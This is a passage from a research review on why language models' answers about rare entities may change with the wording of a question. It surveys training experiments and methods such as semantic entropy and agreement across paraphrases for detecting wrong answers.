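Such a search could make a model produce an answer it had not stored. To check this, Yin and colleagues used the search to try to make models produce false statements. It succeeded for only 3.4% of the statements with LLaMA 2, compared with 1.3% for a random wording. This low rate is reassuring, but a model has often stored the true answer, which makes a false one harder to elicit. It may have stored no answer about an obscure person, so the search could elicit a guess more easily.

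A later survey, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), makes a similar distinction. A model's "outward" boundary contains the facts it gets right under every tested wording, while its "parametric" boundary contains those it gets right under at least one. Both boundaries depend on which wordings researchers test. Adding more wordings can only expand the parametric boundary and shrink the outward one.

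Philosophers have also disagreed about what knowledge requires. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapted five philosophical definitions to language models:

- Crispin Sartwell defines knowledge as true belief, but a belief has to be consistent with related beliefs.
- Robert Nozick also requires a justification for the belief.
- Linda Zagzebski requires the belief to come from a genuine effort to reach the truth.
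- J. L. Austin's definition, as Fierro and colleagues interpret it, requires the belief to lead to other correct and relevant predictions.
- Timothy Williamson treats knowledge as basic and does not define it in terms of belief or justification.

Sartwell and Nozick both exclude lucky guesses, Sartwell because a guess is not a belief and Nozick because a guess has no justification. Sartwell also requires consistency, which applies directly to paraphrases. Fierro and colleagues give the example of a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany under one wording and Hamburg under another. Under Sartwell's definition, the correct answer would not be enough to show that the model knows the capital.

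WikiProfile's rule is closer to Sartwell's definition than a single-question test is, because it requires the model to answer correctly in both directions. But Fierro and colleagues found that most tests of factual knowledge in language models require only one correct answer to one wording. Research on model editing often uses a single correct answer to decide which facts a model knows, but tests paraphrases to decide whether an edit has worked.

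In a survey of 100 philosophers and computer scientists, the two groups preferred different definitions. Researchers do not need to choose one to measure fragility, because they can record how often a model gets each fact right and apply any of the definitions afterwards.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used a graded scale of this kind. They put each question to PaLM 2-S, a Google model, in ten prompts with different sets of four example questions and answers. For each prompt, they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then divided the facts into four categories:

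| Category | Most likely answer | Random samples | Share of facts | Accuracy after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always correct | Not needed for classification | 24% | 98.0% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes correct | Not needed for classification | 23% | 67.6% |
| Weakly known | Never correct | Sometimes correct | 17% | 14.1% |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | 36% | 1.8% |

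The last column shows the model's accuracy on test questions after training on other questions from all four categories. The large differences suggest that the scale reflects how easily the model can recall a fact. A division into known and unknown facts would have put the 98.0% and 14.1% groups together.

The "weakly known" category may include many lucky guesses. With 160 independent random samples, a model with a 1% chance of guessing the answer each time has about an 80% chance of being right at least once.

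Gekhman and colleagues changed the example questions in the prompt but kept the wording of the question itself fixed, so their scale measures sensitivity to the surrounding text rather than to paraphrasing. Using ten wordings of each question instead of ten sets of examples would estimate how often the model gets each fact right across wordings.

Researchers still use these categories but sometimes omit the middle ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) keeps only highly known and unknown facts, to make learning and forgetting easier to measure. Doing the same with the 2024 data would remove 40% of the facts. Those would be the most useful facts to keep in a study of rare entities, because the fragility account predicts that more of the rare facts a model ever gets right will fall in the middle categories.

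## Why would a rarely seen fact depend on its wording?

If an obscure singer's birthplace appears in just one sentence of the training text, a language model can learn to produce the town's name after those particular words without linking it to the singer. A famous singer's birthplace appears in many sentences that have little in common except her name, so the model can predict the town reliably only by linking it to the name. This is the usual explanation for why answers about rare entities might depend more on wording. Much of the evidence for it comes from small models trained on invented facts, and some later experiments are evidence against it.

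### Number of exposures and variety of wording

Writers usually describe an often-mentioned entity in many ways, so natural text rarely shows whether the number of mentions or their variety matters more. One exception is a press release copied by a hundred websites, which gives a model a hundred exposures to a fact in a single wording.

Too few exposures to a fact, or too little variety in the training text, could make correct answers fragile. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever the right answer scores higher than every wrong answer, and each wording shifts this lead by a random amount, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the average lead is 3, the model is right for 99.9% of wordings. If it is 0.5, the model is right for 69%. Too few exposures could explain the smaller lead, because the model would have learned the fact weakly. If more varied training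 text made the shifts half as large, the success rate would rise from 69% to 84% with no change in the average lead.

### One biography or several

An early experiment in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) varied the wording while keeping the number of exposures about the same. The researchers invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, covering birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. Each sentence followed one of about 50 templates.

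They trained a 124-million-parameter model on the biographies and then on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" The table shows how often it correctly answered the same questions about the other half.

| Biographies per person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
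| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five different wordings in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five different wordings, with the sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

The model saw each person roughly 540 times whether it trained on 540 copies of one biography or about 108 copies of each of five. The improvement therefore came from variety, not extra exposures.

When trained on one biography per person, the model could reproduce the text almost perfectly but could rarely answer a question about it. Larger models and longer training did not solve the problem. The model did better on birth dates, answering 33% correctly, because they always came right after the person's name.

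Shuffling the sentences helped more than rewording them, and a further test suggests why. Allen-Zhu and Li froze the model and trained a simple classifier to read each attribute from its hidden states. When each person had one biography in a fixed order, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently linked the employer to the preceding details, such as the birth date and university, rather than directly to the person.

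With five reworded and shuffled biographies, the classifier could identify nearly every attribute before the text had stated any of them. In another test, the model received only a person's name. The better the classifier could then identify the attributes, the better the model answered questions.

These results show that a model can store a fact in a form that depends on its original context. They are less informative about rare entities because even the people with only one biography came up hundreds of times, much like the copied press release. Each attribute also had only one question wording, so the experiment tested whether facts carry over from statements to questions, not whether correct answers stay correct when the question is reworded.

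### Facts seen only a few times

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied a situation closer to that of a rare fact. They resumed training partly trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and inserted passages about fictional entities. Each passage appeared ten times in the same words, ten times in paraphrased form, or just once. They then tracked the probability the models assigned to the correct endings of sentences from the passages and of paraphrases of those sentences.

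Each exposure raised the probability quickly, but it fell as training continued on other text. Identical copies produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases, even when the test sentence was a paraphrase. The gains from copies also faded somewhat faster. By the end of the experiment, ten copies and ten paraphrases had led to similar improvements.

Forgetting differed little between copies and paraphrases on paraphrased test sentences. The measured rate was 0.25 after copies and 0.23 after paraphrases in a model partway through training, and 0.21 after both in a later version.

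Training on paraphrased text almost removed the model's preference for the original sentences over reworded ones, partly because the model was no longer trained repeatedly on the original wording. But it did not make the model clearly better at completing new wordings.

Chang and colleagues suggest that if too much training passes between mentions of a fact, the model loses each gain before the next mention and never learns the fact. They extrapolated this from how quickly the gains faded and did not test it directly. The model would then lack such facts, as the mirroring account holds, but it might learn slightly more common facts weakly, which would make them fragile.

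Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* that paraphrases help only when batches are small. A batch is the set of texts a model processes before each update to its parameters. This finding offers a reason why paraphrases helped so much in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, which used batches of 96 sequences, and so little in Chang and colleagues' experiment, which mostly used batches of 2,048.

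Lee and colleagues continued training OLMo-2 models on 36 recent documents: computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports. They kept the amount of relevant text the same in every condition. In a setup close to OLMo-2's original training, they tested the 7-billion-parameter model with multiple-choice questions about facts in the documents.

| Additional training text | Correct answers |
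|---|---|
| None | 34.3% |
| Copies of the documents | 37.2% |
| The documents and nine paraphrases | 37.5% |
| The documents, paraphrases and new explanations | 40.3% |
| New explanations only | 42.3% |

Another language model wrote the new explanations from the documents, as blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages. A model trained only on these explanations answered questions best, but it was worse at completing sentences from the documents than a model trained on copies.

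Presenting a fact in a new context may therefore help more than paraphrasing it. Similarly, *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that Qwen3 models used a fact more flexibly after training on restatements, questions and implications than after training on the same statement repeatedly. Rare entities probably lack such varied coverage. A minor novelist may have a catalogue entry that several websites reword, but no reviews, interviews or classroom notes.

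### Can descriptions of other entities protect rare ones?

A model may use well-described entities to learn a general method for answering questions, then apply that method to rare entities.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by adding five reworded and shuffled biographies for each of another 100,000 people. They trained the model on questions about only the added people. Accuracy for the original group, who still had one shuffled biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

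The benefit was smaller when the two groups' biographies had different formats, such as when only one group's sentences were shuffled. Replacing the well-described people with ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not solve the problem. What a model learns from articles about famous people may therefore help less with an obscure person who appears only in a table or directory.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) partly explain this effect. They trained models on similar biographies and found that learning had three stages. The models first learned general patterns, such as how common each birthplace was. Their performance then stopped improving for a while, and they learned facts about individuals only after this plateau.

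During the plateau, the model learned to use the person's name when predicting an attribute. To test whether having to learn this caused the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model with attention patterns taken from a model that had already passed the plateau. These patterns determine how much each word draws on earlier words. The new model had no plateau.

They also made some people appear more often than others. This shortened the plateau, apparently because the model developed the mechanism on the people who appeared often and could then use it for everyone. But it slowed the learning of facts about the rarest people. Frequent entities can help a model learn to recall facts in general while leaving less training time for rare ones.

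Zucchet and colleagues tested the model on each person using sentence templates it had never seen for that person, so its knowledge carried over to new wordings. However, each exposure to a person used a new biography, so the model saw rare people both less often and in fewer wordings. We cannot tell from this experiment which of these slowed learning, or whether correct answers about rare people were less stable.

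The best recent evidence that recall methods carry over to new facts comes from Jang, Kim and Lee's *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026). They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small language model, on the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. They trained one copy only on statements, and the other on the same facts in five forms, including questions and short instructions. They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new capitals, all as statements of the form "The capital of X is Y."

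| Request about a new capital | Earlier training on statements only | Earlier training on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |

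Only the first request has the same form as the sentences used to teach the new capitals, and neither copy had seen the other requests in training. Because the copies learned the new facts from identical text, the differences must come from the earlier training. The earlier training also helped, though less, when its facts were about currencies or paired countries with the wrong capitals. Average accuracy on the last two requests in the table was 94.4% after training on currencies and 68.1% after training on wrong capitals.

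Paraphrased statements helped much less than other forms of request. At an exposure of 5%, accuracy on the "- Capital of X:" request reached 38.1% with the varied forms and 0.3% with paraphrased statements. Training four times as long on the new facts left the copy trained only on statements at 0%.

Jang and colleagues traced much of the difference to the hidden state just before the answer. When they replaced the state from the failing list request with the state from the statement, accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. A general adjustment to this state worked almost as well for capitals when it was calculated from birth years (91.0%) as when it was calculated from capitals (92.1%). The model therefore seems to use the same method of recall for different facts, and even for different relations.

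Web text contains every common form of question many times, so a model trained on it can learn to handle those forms even when the question is about a rare fact. An unusual form should then affect answers about rare and popular facts alike. This is a serious objection to the idea that rare facts depend on their wording because they appear in few wordings.

But varied earlier training helped little with "X's capital is" and made the model worse at "The city that is the capital of X is". A popular fact may have appeared in such wordings during training, while a rare one probably has not. Rewording could therefore hurt recall of rare facts more mainly when the new wording is less common, and a study with a few standard templates would miss this. The experiment also didn't include weakly learned facts, since both copies of the model recalled nearly all the new capitals in the original wording.

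### Do the results hold for larger models?

These experiments provide only limited evidence about large models. The invented biographies describe a few independent attributes using a limited set of templates, while web text includes questions, translations, arguments and links between facts. Large models are also trained on text about far more entities, from which they can learn general methods of recall. Jang and colleagues found the same broad contrast in several models, but the largest had 1.5 billion parameters.

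Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, used natural text on a larger scale. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on English web text and another on text from the same source that they had translated into Spanish and back, so the two models learned from much the same information in different words.

When a multiple-choice test scores options by their probability, an unfamiliar phrasing can lower the correct option's score. ParaEval, a method proposed by Janeiro and colleagues, gives each option up to six phrasings and scores it by the most probable one. They tested models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, in which a model chooses how a passage continues.

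| Test and scoring method | Original English | Translated and back |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, original phrasing | 72.3% | 70.0% |
| ARC-Easy, best phrasing | 70.4% | 70.3% |
| HellaSwag, original phrasing | 44.5% | 40.1% |
| HellaSwag, best phrasing | 41.5% | 42.7% |

The gap almost disappeared on ARC-Easy and reversed on HellaSwag. The method also reduced most of the gaps between English and Spanish models with up to 8 billion parameters. For the largest pair, the gap on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, fell from 3.4 to 0.4 percentage points.

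Familiar wording can therefore affect scores even when models have learned from similar information. But the reversal on HellaSwag shows that best-phrasing scores are not a neutral measure of knowledge either, because they depend on the phrasing of the wrong options as well as the right one. For the 1-billion-parameter English model, paraphrasing only the correct options raised accuracy on ARC-Easy by about 8 points, and paraphrasing only the wrong ones lowered it by about 12.

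The experiment provides only indirect evidence about rare facts. It varied the wording of the answers rather than the questions, and it compared two styles of training text rather than text with more or less variety. It also did not separate rare entities from popular ones. ParaEval is designed to test whether a model has learned an answer in at least one form, so it removes the variation across wordings that a study of fragility has to measure.

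### Rare and popular entities inside a model

If models link facts more directly to the names of well-described entities, this might be visible in their internal processing. Bajpai and colleagues compared how Llama-2 processed groups of 50 PopQA questions with high, medium and low popularity. They converted the hidden state after each layer into a prediction of the next word and measured how far that prediction was from the correct answer. The prediction approached the correct answer in earlier layers for popular questions than for less popular ones.

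Contrary to what the fragility account predicts, activity in the middle layers varied more across ten wordings of the same question when the entity was popular than when it was rare. The model also attended less to the subject's name and the words for the relation when the entity was popular.

Like the answer scores in the same study, this is weak evidence against the fragility account because it does not separate correct answers from incorrect ones. When a model has nothing specific to recall about an entity, its internal activity may look much the same under every wording. Bajpai and colleagues also found that wording affected the model's predictions more as those predictions approached the correct answer, which happened earlier for popular questions.

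The groups were small and the models date from 2023. One of the supporting results, that the model confuses different relations more often for popular subjects, has a p-value of 0.097, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Researchers could test the fragility account by repeating the comparison with only facts the model gets right under one wording, and checking whether differences in its internal activity predict failures under other wordings.

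### Separating frequency from variety in natural text

Researchers could use a model whose training text is public, such as OLMo, to compare entities that have similar numbers of mentions but different numbers of distinct descriptions. They would have to count copies and near-copies of a passage as one description. If variety matters, correct answers about the entities with more distinct descriptions should stay correct more often when the question is reworded. If only frequency matters, answers about the two groups should be about equally stable.

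Such a comparison would need to stay within one relation and one type of entity, because companies with widely copied press releases differ from villages with automatically written articles in many other ways. Developers also remove many duplicates before training, which leaves fewer entities with many mentions but little variety. A new description often adds facts, so a benefit from varied descriptions might come from the extra information rather than the wording.

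Training experiments can avoid these problems by setting both quantities directly. *Facts in Stats* (2025) specifies how often each fact appears in each template, so researchers could vary the number of templates while keeping total exposures fixed. *Hubble* (2025) includes models with 1 and 8 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, with paraphrased biographies inserted. Researchers could ask these models reworded questions and compare the results with those for biographies repeated in the same words.

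The training data in such an experiment should also include many facts about well-described entities. Otherwise, the model may never learn the general methods of recall that Jang and colleagues found, which would make rare facts look more dependent on their wording than they are in a model trained on ordinary text.

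## Does agreement across wordings show that an answer is right?

If a model gives the same answer under five wordings of a question, that answer is more likely to be right. The increase depends on how often the model repeats its wrong answers and how often it is right about entities of that kind. Most answers about rare entities are wrong, so even when all five answers agree, the chance that they are right can be close to one half.

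### Answers that are right by default

Suppose a model knows nothing about 100 obscure people and answers "politician" whenever asked for their occupation. If 20 of them are politicians, the model gets those 20 right under every wording. Consistency given correctness is then 100% and Cohen's kappa is 1, both the highest possible scores. These answers would not be knowledge under Sartwell's or Nozick's definition, but a test based only on the answers would count them as stable knowledge.

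Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* how much of a model's apparent knowledge can consist of such guesses. They tested BERT-large on LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank statements in which a few answers are very common. They then built WIKI-UNI, which has the same 41 relations, but all the answers to a given relation are equally common.

| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
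| Facts covered by the five most common correct answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Facts for which BERT gave one of its five most common answers | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| Accuracy | 30.4% | 16.5% |

BERT gave a few answers disproportionately often in both sets, even though no answer was especially common in WIKI-UNI. Its accuracy fell by almost half on WIKI-UNI. Cao and colleagues also hid the subject, so that BERT's input was, for example, only "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, the distribution of its answers still had a correlation above 0.6 with the distribution when the subjects were included.

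However, BERT was doing more than guessing. A rule that always gave the most common answer would be right for 1.7% of the facts in WIKI-UNI, about a tenth of BERT's score. Some of the difference may come from clues in the names, such as an Italian surname.

The default answer can also change with the wording. For questions about where people worked, BERT was 11% accurate with the phrase "used to work in" and 40% accurate with "was born in", although the second phrase describes where someone was born, not where they worked. It led BERT to guess places that happened to be common answers in LAMA.

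A model that hasn't stored a fact may still guess a default answer that happens to be correct. That answer can stay the same across every wording, or it can change because a new wording brings up a different default. If it changes, a study of consistency would record the fact as fragile, even though the model never stored it. This is more likely to distort results for rare entities, because guesses make up a larger share of the correct answers about them.

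One way to detect default answers is to ask the same questions about invented people with similar names. If the model outputs "politician" for them too, five matching "politician" answers about a real person are weak evidence that it has any information about her. The test cannot prove that it has none, since it may also have learned that she is a politician.

### Errors that a model repeats

Wrong answers about famous people often have a different cause from wrong answers about obscure people. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, a model might say Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together. If the model knows nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston, it might say she was born in Portland, an answer that has little to do with her name.

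The researchers separated the two kinds of error by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to later words and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They called a wrong answer *associated* if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and *unassociated* otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B answered 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. It gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. For the least viewed subjects, 94% of its answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors, compared with 34% and 14% for the most viewed. The rest were correct.

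The threshold is strict, because many correct answers must also fall below the average for correct answers. Some "unassociated" errors may therefore still depend partly on the subject's name.

The experiment used one template per relation, so it did not measure whether either kind of error is stable under paraphrase. But the researchers also sampled five answers to the same wording, for 200 facts of each type, and checked whether agreement among the answers could distinguish correct answers from errors. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher agreement score than a randomly chosen error. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. For LLaMA-3-8B, the AUROC was 0.84 against unassociated errors and only 0.62 against associated ones. The results for Mistral-7B were almost the same.

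This suggests that most errors about rare people are the less stable kind, which would make agreement more informative for rare people. But page views alone distinguished correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.87, so in a mixed set of famous and obscure people, agreement could look useful mainly because the model gives the same answer more often for famous people. The researchers did not test agreement within the least viewed group. They also left out relations that are easy to guess, such as citizenship, where stable default answers are most likely.

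A model may even repeat a wrong answer when it has stored the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts. They then added an introduction before the question, in which either a child asked for help with a school project or two students were taking a test. They collected the answers that were now wrong and measured how certain the model was of them.

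For each of three measures of certainty, researchers chose the threshold that best separated correct answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still scored above it. The problem was worse in models trained to follow instructions. About 20% of wrong answers from the base version of Mistral-7B began with a token that the model gave a probability of at least 0.5, while in the instruction-trained version about 20% began with a token given at least 0.9.

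Many of these confident errors occurred on the same questions with both introductions. Of the TriviaQA questions that Mistral-7B got confidently wrong with at least one introduction, it got 28% confidently wrong with both. The overlap was 5% for randomly chosen sets of wrong answers of the same size.

These introductions changed only the text around the question, and the one about the students had deliberate spelling mistakes. Simhi and colleagues also did not divide the results by popularity. Still, the experiment shows why asking again in the same setting can fail. The model may confidently repeat a wrong answer when a different setting would have produced the right one.

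### What agreement means when most answers are wrong

Suppose 90% of a model's correct answers and 15% of its wrong ones stay the same under every wording. If it answers 750 out of 1,000 questions about popular entities correctly, then 675 of its correct answers and about 38 of its 250 wrong ones stay the same. An answer that stays the same is therefore right about 95% of the time.

Out of 1,000 questions about rare entities, the model answers only 200 correctly. Of its answers, 180 correct ones and 120 wrong ones stay the same under every wording, so an answer that stays the same is right only 60% of the time. The table adds two other possibilities for rare entities, one in which correct answers change easily with wording and one in which wrong answers vary more across wordings.

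| Group | Accuracy | Correct answers with full agreement | Wrong answers with full agreement | Chance that an agreed answer is right | Chance that the first answer is right if wordings disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 75% | 90% | 15% | 95% | 26% |
| Rare | 20% | 90% | 15% | 60% | 3% |
| Rare, fragile truths | 20% | 60% | 15% | 50% | 11% |
| Rare, scattered errors | 20% | 90% | 5% | 82% | 3% |

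Full agreement is six times as common among correct answers as among wrong ones (90% versus 15%), so it multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by six. For popular entities, the odds rise from 3:1 to 18:1. For rare entities, which start at 1:4, they rise to only 1.5:1.

The multiplier falls from 6 to 4 if correct answers agree less often across wordings, and rises to 18 if wrong answers agree less often. Judging how far to trust agreement about rare entities therefore requires measuring how often both correct and wrong answers agree. For an agreed answer about a rare entity to be as reliable as one about a popular entity, the multiplier would have to be 72, which means that if 90% of correct answers agreed, at most 1.25% of wrong answers could.

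The mix of errors also affects how often wrong answers agree across wordings. Suppose that all wordings agree for 90% of correct answers, 60% of associated errors and 10% of unassociated errors. If we combine these invented rates with the proportions for LLaMA-3-8B, all wordings would agree for about 25% of the wrong answers about the most viewed subjects and about 11% of those about the least viewed. But an agreed answer would be right 80% of the time for the most viewed subjects and 31% of the time for the least viewed. So even if a model repeats its errors less often for rare entities, its agreed answers about them can still be less likely to be right, because it is less accurate.

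A developer who measures how well agreement predicts correctness on a test set full of famous people will therefore overestimate how well it does so for obscure people. The test needs to use the same kind of entities that the model will be asked about, and preferably the same relation.

### Repeating a question or rewording it

Repeating a question in the same words is the simpler way to measure agreement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a method that compares the meanings of the answers instead of their exact words. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) uses a version with three steps:

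1. The model answers the same question *k* times, with some randomness.
2. A second model puts two answers in the same group if each one implies the other with a probability above 0.5.
3. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the entropy *H* is the sum of −*p* log *p* over all groups. Dividing *H* by log *k* gives a score between 0 and 1.

For example, if six of ten answers mean "journalist", three mean "politician" and one means "lawyer", the score is 0.39. If all ten mean "politician", the score is 0, which indicates no uncertainty, even if the person is a journalist.

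Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect *confabulations*, their term for arbitrary wrong answers, which are only some of the errors that models make. It detects them fairly well. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, it consistently detected errors better than the model's confidence in individual tokens did.

Checking for agreement misses errors that a model repeats. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that LLaMA3-8B-Instruct gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its errors on SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles. To address this, the paper proposes training models to give more varied answers.

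Semantic entropy can also be too high. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) found that longer answers tend to fall into more groups. If almost every answer forms its own group, the score is close to its maximum for every question and no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) reworded the question instead of repeating it in *Just rephrase it!*. A model wrote ten versions of each question, and a separate copy of the same model gave its most likely answer to each version. The most common answer became the final answer, and its share of the ten answers became the confidence score. If two of three versions produced "Athens" and one produced "Paris", the confidence score for Athens would be 67%.

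Yang and colleagues tested four kinds of rewording, from replacing words with synonyms to lengthening the question, on three sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about science. The table compares longer rewordings with repeated sampling of the original question on ARC-Challenge, the harder of two sets of school science questions. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score measures the squared error of the confidence scores and also gets worse when accuracy is low. Lower values are better for both.

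| Model | Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Same wording | 74.6% | 0.272 | 0.511 | 0.60 |
| Mistral-7B | Longer rewordings | 60.2% | 0.133 | 0.509 | 0.85 |
| Llama-2-7B | Same wording | 43.6% | 0.201 | 0.761 | 0.60 |
| Llama-2-7B | Longer rewordings | 37.3% | 0.112 | 0.778 | 0.69 |
| Llama-2-13B | Same wording | 46.2% | 0.125 | 0.679 | 0.75 |
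| Llama-2-13B | Longer rewordings | 44.1% | 0.154 | 0.715 | 0.78 |

Rewording the questions separated right from wrong answers better in all three models, and much better in Mistral-7B. But it also made the models less accurate, and the Brier score hardly changed or got worse. If rewording adds errors on questions where the model's answers also disagree with each other, those errors are easy to detect and raise the AUROC without making the original answers easier to judge.

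Yang and colleagues suggest that some rewordings destroyed the meaning of the question. Others added information. For example, one question asked which part of the digestive system first causes chemical changes to food, and the longer version added a mention of "enzyme secretion".

Combining rewording with random sampling did not always help. For Llama-2-13B, randomly sampling answers to reworded questions gave a lower AUROC than randomly sampling answers to the original question. This was true of all four kinds of rewording on all three test sets.

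Across the experiments, the Brier score was best with about five rewordings. Using more improved calibration and the AUROC but slightly reduced accuracy.

Yang and colleagues also offer a theory of why the method works. Suppose that a model's first-choice answer leads its second by *L*, and that each rewording shifts this lead by a random amount from a standard logistic distribution. The model then gives its first choice for a fraction 1/(1 + e^−*L*) of the wordings. This fraction equals the probability that the model gives that answer when its internal state is at its average. For example, a lead of 2 produces 88% agreement.

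In this theory, agreement across wordings lets a user estimate a probability that many commercial models do not provide. But this is the probability the model assigns to an answer, which can be high even when the answer is wrong. If the model assigns a high probability to "politician" for any unfamiliar person, most rewordings will produce "politician" and the confidence score will be high. The proof also assumes only two possible answers and a particular amount of random variation, which real rewordings may not have.

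Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) applied a similar idea in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* to 7,731 Wikidata facts, with five wordings for each of 60 relations. For each fact, they compared the probabilities of complete statements, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran", and turned them into confidence scores. The table shows Brier scores for three ways of measuring confidence. On their scale, a constant confidence of 50% scores 0.25.

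| Model | Accuracy | Confidence under one wording | Share of wordings that agree | Confidence averaged over wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 15.6% | 0.241 | 0.273 | 0.130 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.0% | 0.155 | 0.153 | 0.095 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.2% | 0.130 | 0.110 | 0.076 |

The averaged score is the model's average confidence across all wordings, counting zero for any wording that doesn't lead to the final answer. It did best for all three models. Plain agreement was slightly better than a single wording for Llama-3.1-8B but worse for OPT-125M, the least accurate of the three. Kissling and colleagues conclude that plain agreement is not enough to measure confidence.

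Their rule for choosing a final answer may exaggerate the benefit of averaging. They chose the answer with the lowest confidence when the five wordings led to different answers. This probably made more final answers wrong but also gave those answers low confidence, which improves the Brier score. Averaging still helped in practice. For Gemma-7B, rejecting answers with an averaged confidence below 0.1 removed less than 30% of the facts and raised accuracy on the rest by about 15 percentage points.

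In both studies, the model chose from a fixed list of answers, and neither study reports results for rare entities. The set that Kissling and colleagues used was designed to avoid relying on rare Wikidata entries. Plain agreement worked poorly for OPT-125M, which suggests that it could also work poorly where a stronger model has low accuracy. However, a weak model answering ordinary questions may make different errors from a strong model answering obscure ones.

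The best available comparison on a set with many rare entities is still the PopQA-TP regression. In it, agreement across repeated samples predicted correct answers better than agreement across wordings did, and adding agreement across wordings improved the prediction slightly. Rabinovich and colleagues did not report this comparison separately for rare entities.

Some newer methods use paraphrases in *conformal prediction*, which gives a set of possible answers sized to contain the correct one at a fixed rate, such as 90%. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) checks its paraphrases on multiple-choice questions about reading, everyday situations and medicine. The usual guarantee holds only on average over all questions. If popular entities make up 80% of the questions, a method can reach 90% overall with 95% for popular entities and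 only 70% for rare ones.

### When to trust, abstain or look up the answer

Whether a system should give an agreed answer depends partly on how much harm an error would do. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. In the earlier table, an agreed answer about a popular entity is above this threshold, but one about a rare entity is not in any of the three cases, including the one with scattered errors.

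For rare entities, the safest policy is therefore to look up the answer even if every wording gets the same one. If nobody can look it up, the system should say that it does not know, or at least that the answer is uncertain. Where mistakes do little harm, as in a casual quiz, an answer with a 60% chance of being right may be good enough.

A lookup has to find text about the right entity, because passages about another subject hardly helped the Atlas model in tests by Hagström and colleagues. Obscure people often share a name with someone else, so a system should check a date, place or profession before it accepts a match.

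Agreement is also better evidence of a right answer for some relations than for others. Suppose a model guesses independently under five wordings. If it picks from ten equally likely answers, all five guesses match only once in 10,000 cases. If it gives one particular answer 80% of the time, all five match in about a third of cases. Agreement on an obscure film's director is therefore better evidence than agreement on someone's religion, unless the model tends to guess the same director for films of that kind.

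Agreement can still help decide which answers to check first. An archive with 1,000 answers about obscure people and time to check 300 could start with those that stay the same across wordings, if it wants to publish as many correct answers as possible. In the example with 20% accuracy and 15% agreement among wrong answers, it would find 180 correct answers this way, compared with about 60 in a random sample of 300.

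### What disagreement leaves undecided

If a model gives different answers under different wordings, at least one answer is wrong, unless the question has several correct answers or the rewording changes its meaning. But disagreement does not show whether the model has stored the fact.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) classifies errors by how the model answers under other wordings. If the model is wrong under the original wording but right under at least one other, the error is a *semantic illusion*. If it is wrong under every wording and never expresses uncertainty, the error is a *confabulation*. Farquhar and colleagues use that word differently. Ten identical wrong answers would be a confabulation under the 2026 paper's definition, but semantic entropy would not detect them at all.

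*Hallucination-R1* focuses on the opposite change, in which the model is right under the original wording and wrong under a paraphrase. It treats such failures as a practical sign of unstable knowledge, while acknowledging that it is hard to determine directly whether a model knows a fact. The same pair of answers can receive either label, depending on which wording the researchers happened to call the original.

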